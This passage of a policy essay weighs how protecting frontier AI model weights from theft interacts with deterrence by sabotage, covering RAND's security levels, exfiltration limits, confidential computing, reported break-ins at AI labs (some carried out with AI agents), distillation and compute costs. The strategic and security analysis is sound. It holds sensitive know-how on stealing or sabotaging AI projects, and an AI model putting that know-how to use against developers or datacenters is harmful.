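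Delaney replies that a shortage of chips may keep China from competing even with the same models. In the example of the two states, this is one reason the thief might advance at only half the leader's pace. As a simplification, suppose research speed depended on chips alone. Six months after the theft, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would again be more than five months behind, while a thief with as many chips as the leader would still be level. A Chinese government that understood this would still have a reason to threaten American datacenters, because stolen weights would not make up for its shortage of chips.

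Hendrycks also regards chips as the main American advantage, and told Frazier and colleagues that the United States and China were roughly tied on almost everything else. But the supply chain for those chips ends in Taiwan. Hendrycks cited forecasts that put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more, and expected an invasion or blockade to end the American advantage in computing power. If that happened and China could steal American models, it would have much less need to sabotage the datacenters that produce them.

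## Protecting weights without ending deterrence

Even with the replies to the objection, security is still needed to prevent a good deal of theft. But better security can also undermine MAIM, because many of the weaknesses that let a spy copy a model also let a saboteur damage it. For example, an engineer working for a foreign agency could steal the weights or corrupt a training run. A developer's choice of security measures determines how far it can prevent copying while staying open to disruption.

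### Copying and disruption

Security engineers distinguish a system's confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its contents) from its integrity (nobody has altered it) and its availability (it works when needed). Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, while sabotage attacks integrity or availability. The sabotage methods in *Superintelligence Strategy* include poisoning training data, corrupting weights, and undermining power or cooling. A rival can do all of these without copying anything. Barnett and Scher likewise list security against sabotage and security for weights as separate research problems.

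The size of model weights helps a developer that wants to prevent theft without also blocking sabotage. A RAND report (Nevo et al., 2024) notes that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Suppose the weights take up seven terabytes, and the developer lets only one megabyte per second leave the machines that hold them. That is enough for about 10,000 answers of 1,000 words every minute, but a thief using the whole allowance would need 81 days to get the weights out. The limit would hardly hinder a saboteur, who may only have to bring in a few kilobytes of malicious code.

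Other measures separate the two less cleanly. The effects in this table are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Effect on copying | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Large | Almost none |
| Software that lets staff use the weights but not download them | Large | Small |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use | Large | Blocks some tampering, but not power cuts or strikes |
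| Staff vetting and fewer people with access | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of networks and suppliers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bunkers, spare datacenters and backups | None, or harmful if there are more copies to guard | Large |

The encrypted hardware in the third row is called confidential computing. A computer normally decrypts a file before working on it, so an intruder who controls the machine can read the contents from memory. With confidential computing, a protected part of the chip holds the decrypted data and receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both mainly defend against theft, but checking for approved software would also catch some attempts to alter the training code.

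RAND advises against depending on any single barrier, which is a reason not to rely on the first three rows alone. To stop criminal groups and insiders, it recommends two independent layers of security and assumes that attackers will have unexpected access. It also advises developers to secure the whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". A precaution against theft might therefore also stop a rival from sabotaging the cooling.

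Strong protection of weights would probably make covert sabotage harder, even if the developer didn't intend it to. Open attacks would remain possible, because encrypting the weights doesn't protect a data center's power lines or building.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's report proposed a scale, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, for rating how well a developer protects its weights from theft. The scale does not cover integrity or availability, so a high rating does not mean that a datacenter could survive sabotage.

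| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

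Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend a standard of security that should stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders but not superpowers. Judging by the wording of the two documents, this is roughly RAND's SL3. The comparison is imperfect because an employee working for a foreign intelligence service would be harder to stop than the disgruntled employees RAND has in mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be close to that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments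 without access to its internal systems.

That objection could affect the exact rating, but it doesn't change much for MAIM. Faisal recounts that in a risk report that August, Anthropic said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Security also varies across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

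AI companies are trying to improve their security. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The US government declared in 2024 that protecting AI from foreign intelligence services was official policy, but *AI Security Priorities* finds that the government has made no clear commitments about protecting privately owned systems.

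Part of the cost of the highest level is financial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, although developers could make some improvements quickly. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public funding for measures that no single company could justify commercially. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the Financial Times story, warns that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies.

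Another part of the cost is lost business. Customers expect a model to be online all the time, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it. A company that cut its best model off from the internet would be safer but have little to sell. An intelligence recursion needs no customers, so the commercial cost of extreme security would be lowest for the projects that rivals fear most.

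### How much security a supporter of MAIM should want

In the review for IAPS, Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5. Without that level of security, rivals could see more of each other's projects and carry out more effective cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to turn to physical strikes. Delaney advises people who prefer racing to harden datacenters in advance and invest in distributed training, which spreads a training run over several sites.

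This advice leaves room for level 4. A developer at SL4 could stop most of a superpower's routine spying but not its top-priority operations. A government would presumably give top priority to sabotaging a project that it thought might destroy it, so the threat of sabotage behind MAIM would survive while routine theft of commercial models became harder. But the same government could also give top priority to stealing the model, and level 4 would then fail to prevent theft when theft mattered most.

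A developer might instead vary its security by stage. RAND treats training, research and deployment as separate environments, so the developer could leave the training cluster relatively exposed and secure the finished weights more tightly. This would help keep a training run open to sabotage early on, but it would do little to prevent theft late in the run, because the checkpoints on the exposed cluster would already be capable models.

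Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the choice will stay open. They expect states to protect frontier projects much more heavily as the stakes rise, and think these projects might use so many AIs to find and fix software flaws that even a superpower's hackers would struggle. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage impractical. MAIM would then depend only on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable because a state might fire on a datacenter it wrongly believed was training its rival's most advanced system, and risk a nuclear war.

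Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument supports Delaney's advice if developers can still choose to remain penetrable. But they also note that few cyberattacks have done severe and targeted damage, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. If so, the quieter forms of sabotage may never have been very effective, and a developer that left its weights exposed to preserve them would be giving up much security for little deterrence. They do not reject deterrence altogether, because they think a race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

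*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to deter conflict and avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also relies on resilience, combined with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

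Resilience makes sabotage less effective, so it removes much of what MAIM depends on. It could still limit the harm from theft, because defences against AI-enabled weapons work the same way whether the adversary built its model or stole it. But it does not prevent theft, and some forms might encourage it. Spare datacenters with backup copies keep a project going after an attack, but each is another place to steal the weights from.

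American deterrence policy raises the same difficulty. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets highest for importance. A supporter of MAIM would welcome deterring theft but not sabotage, because a credible threat to punish sabotage would protect a bid for dominance much as a bunker would. The United States could promise to punish theft and say less about sabotage, but that would be awkward to explain to the companies concerned.

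Inspections could reduce the need to leave security weak enough for rivals to spy on a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. If inspectors could confirm that a project was not attempting a recursion, rivals would not need spies in its network, and the developer could guard its weights more closely. Rivals would still need a way to stop the project if it failed an inspection. Tighter security would prevent most covert sabotage, leaving attacks on power and buildings, or an off-switch under joint control. Without inspections, a sudden move to the highest security might alarm a rival, which could not tell whether the developer was keeping out thieves or hiding a recursion.

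### Leaks, break-ins and imitation

There is little public evidence of weight theft. RAND's report counts one, or perhaps two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, someone with legitimate access passed on the weights. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know.

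Evidence of weak security around the weights is easier to find:

- **OpenAI, September 2026.** Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into the company, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports.
- **Anthropic, October 2026.** The security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through third-party software, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed weights or source code, according to eSecurity Planet (October 2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*.
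- **OpenAI, October 2026.** Police arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot (October 2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested...*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

These cases suggest that spying on a company may be considerably easier than stealing its model, which is close to what MAIM needs. A rival could learn a great deal about a company's plans from a microphone in an executive's conference room without obtaining any weights. None of the cases shows that an outsider could copy a frontier model, since salary records and weights should sit behind different defences.

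A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A flaw at OpenAI might have made distillation cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a way to move reasoning traces, the steps a model works through before answering, from one model to another.

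Encrypting the weights does not stop distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which the company sells. RAND's scale includes some measures against it, such as limiting how many questions one account can ask. The imitator also has to pay for training, usually gets an imperfect copy, and can only imitate a model that it can question. A company that keeps its best model for internal use prevents outsiders from distilling it, but the weights can still be stolen.

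Open-weight models narrow the gap further. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, and researchers say China's embrace of them is closing the distance, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Banerjee argues that this makes a stolen model less valuable. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be a more valuable target. If it made research five times as fast, a lagging state could in principle do six months of work in about five weeks.

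Distillation and open release probably matter more than theft in ordinary competition over commercial models, and good weight security would not stop either. They matter less for models that might start a recursion, because a developer may never offer those models to the public.

### Whether chips still limit a thief

The defenders' reply that a thief still needs large datacenters depends on how much computing advanced AI requires. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

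An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the $30,000 per chip that Hendrycks gave, the chips would cost about $870 million. That would be prohibitive for most states and all terrorist groups, but not for a superpower.

The number of chips required also falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a state could reach the same capability with about 4,800 chips after one year and about 800 after two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that as algorithms, hardware and distributed training improve, developers will eventually not need big datacenters to go beyond today's frontier. Deterrence that relies on finding and disabling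 those datacenters could therefore delay progress but not stop it permanently.

This evidence shows that training costs less than outsiders had thought, so a superpower would save less by stealing weights, which makes theft somewhat less attractive. The lower cost also makes the research behind a model more valuable relative to its weights.

A thief who wants to run a recursion on a stolen model still needs many chips. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. Suppose a group of 80 chips can run 100 copies of a stolen model at once. The 100,000 copies in Hendrycks's example would then need 80,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the training run above. On these invented numbers, the thief could skip the training run but would still need a site with 80,000 chips, which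 would be hard to hide.

The limit is much weaker for other uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that clear rules of escalation have little deterrent value if rogue regimes acquire large troves of chips, but a regime that wants to misuse one stolen model may need only a few servers. A thief might not even need the model to use some of the most dangerous discoveries made with it. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects much of the world's data. A discovery of that kind could fit in a short document. A government that stole it might be able to use it on computers it already owned, even after the datacenter where an AI made the discovery had been disabled.
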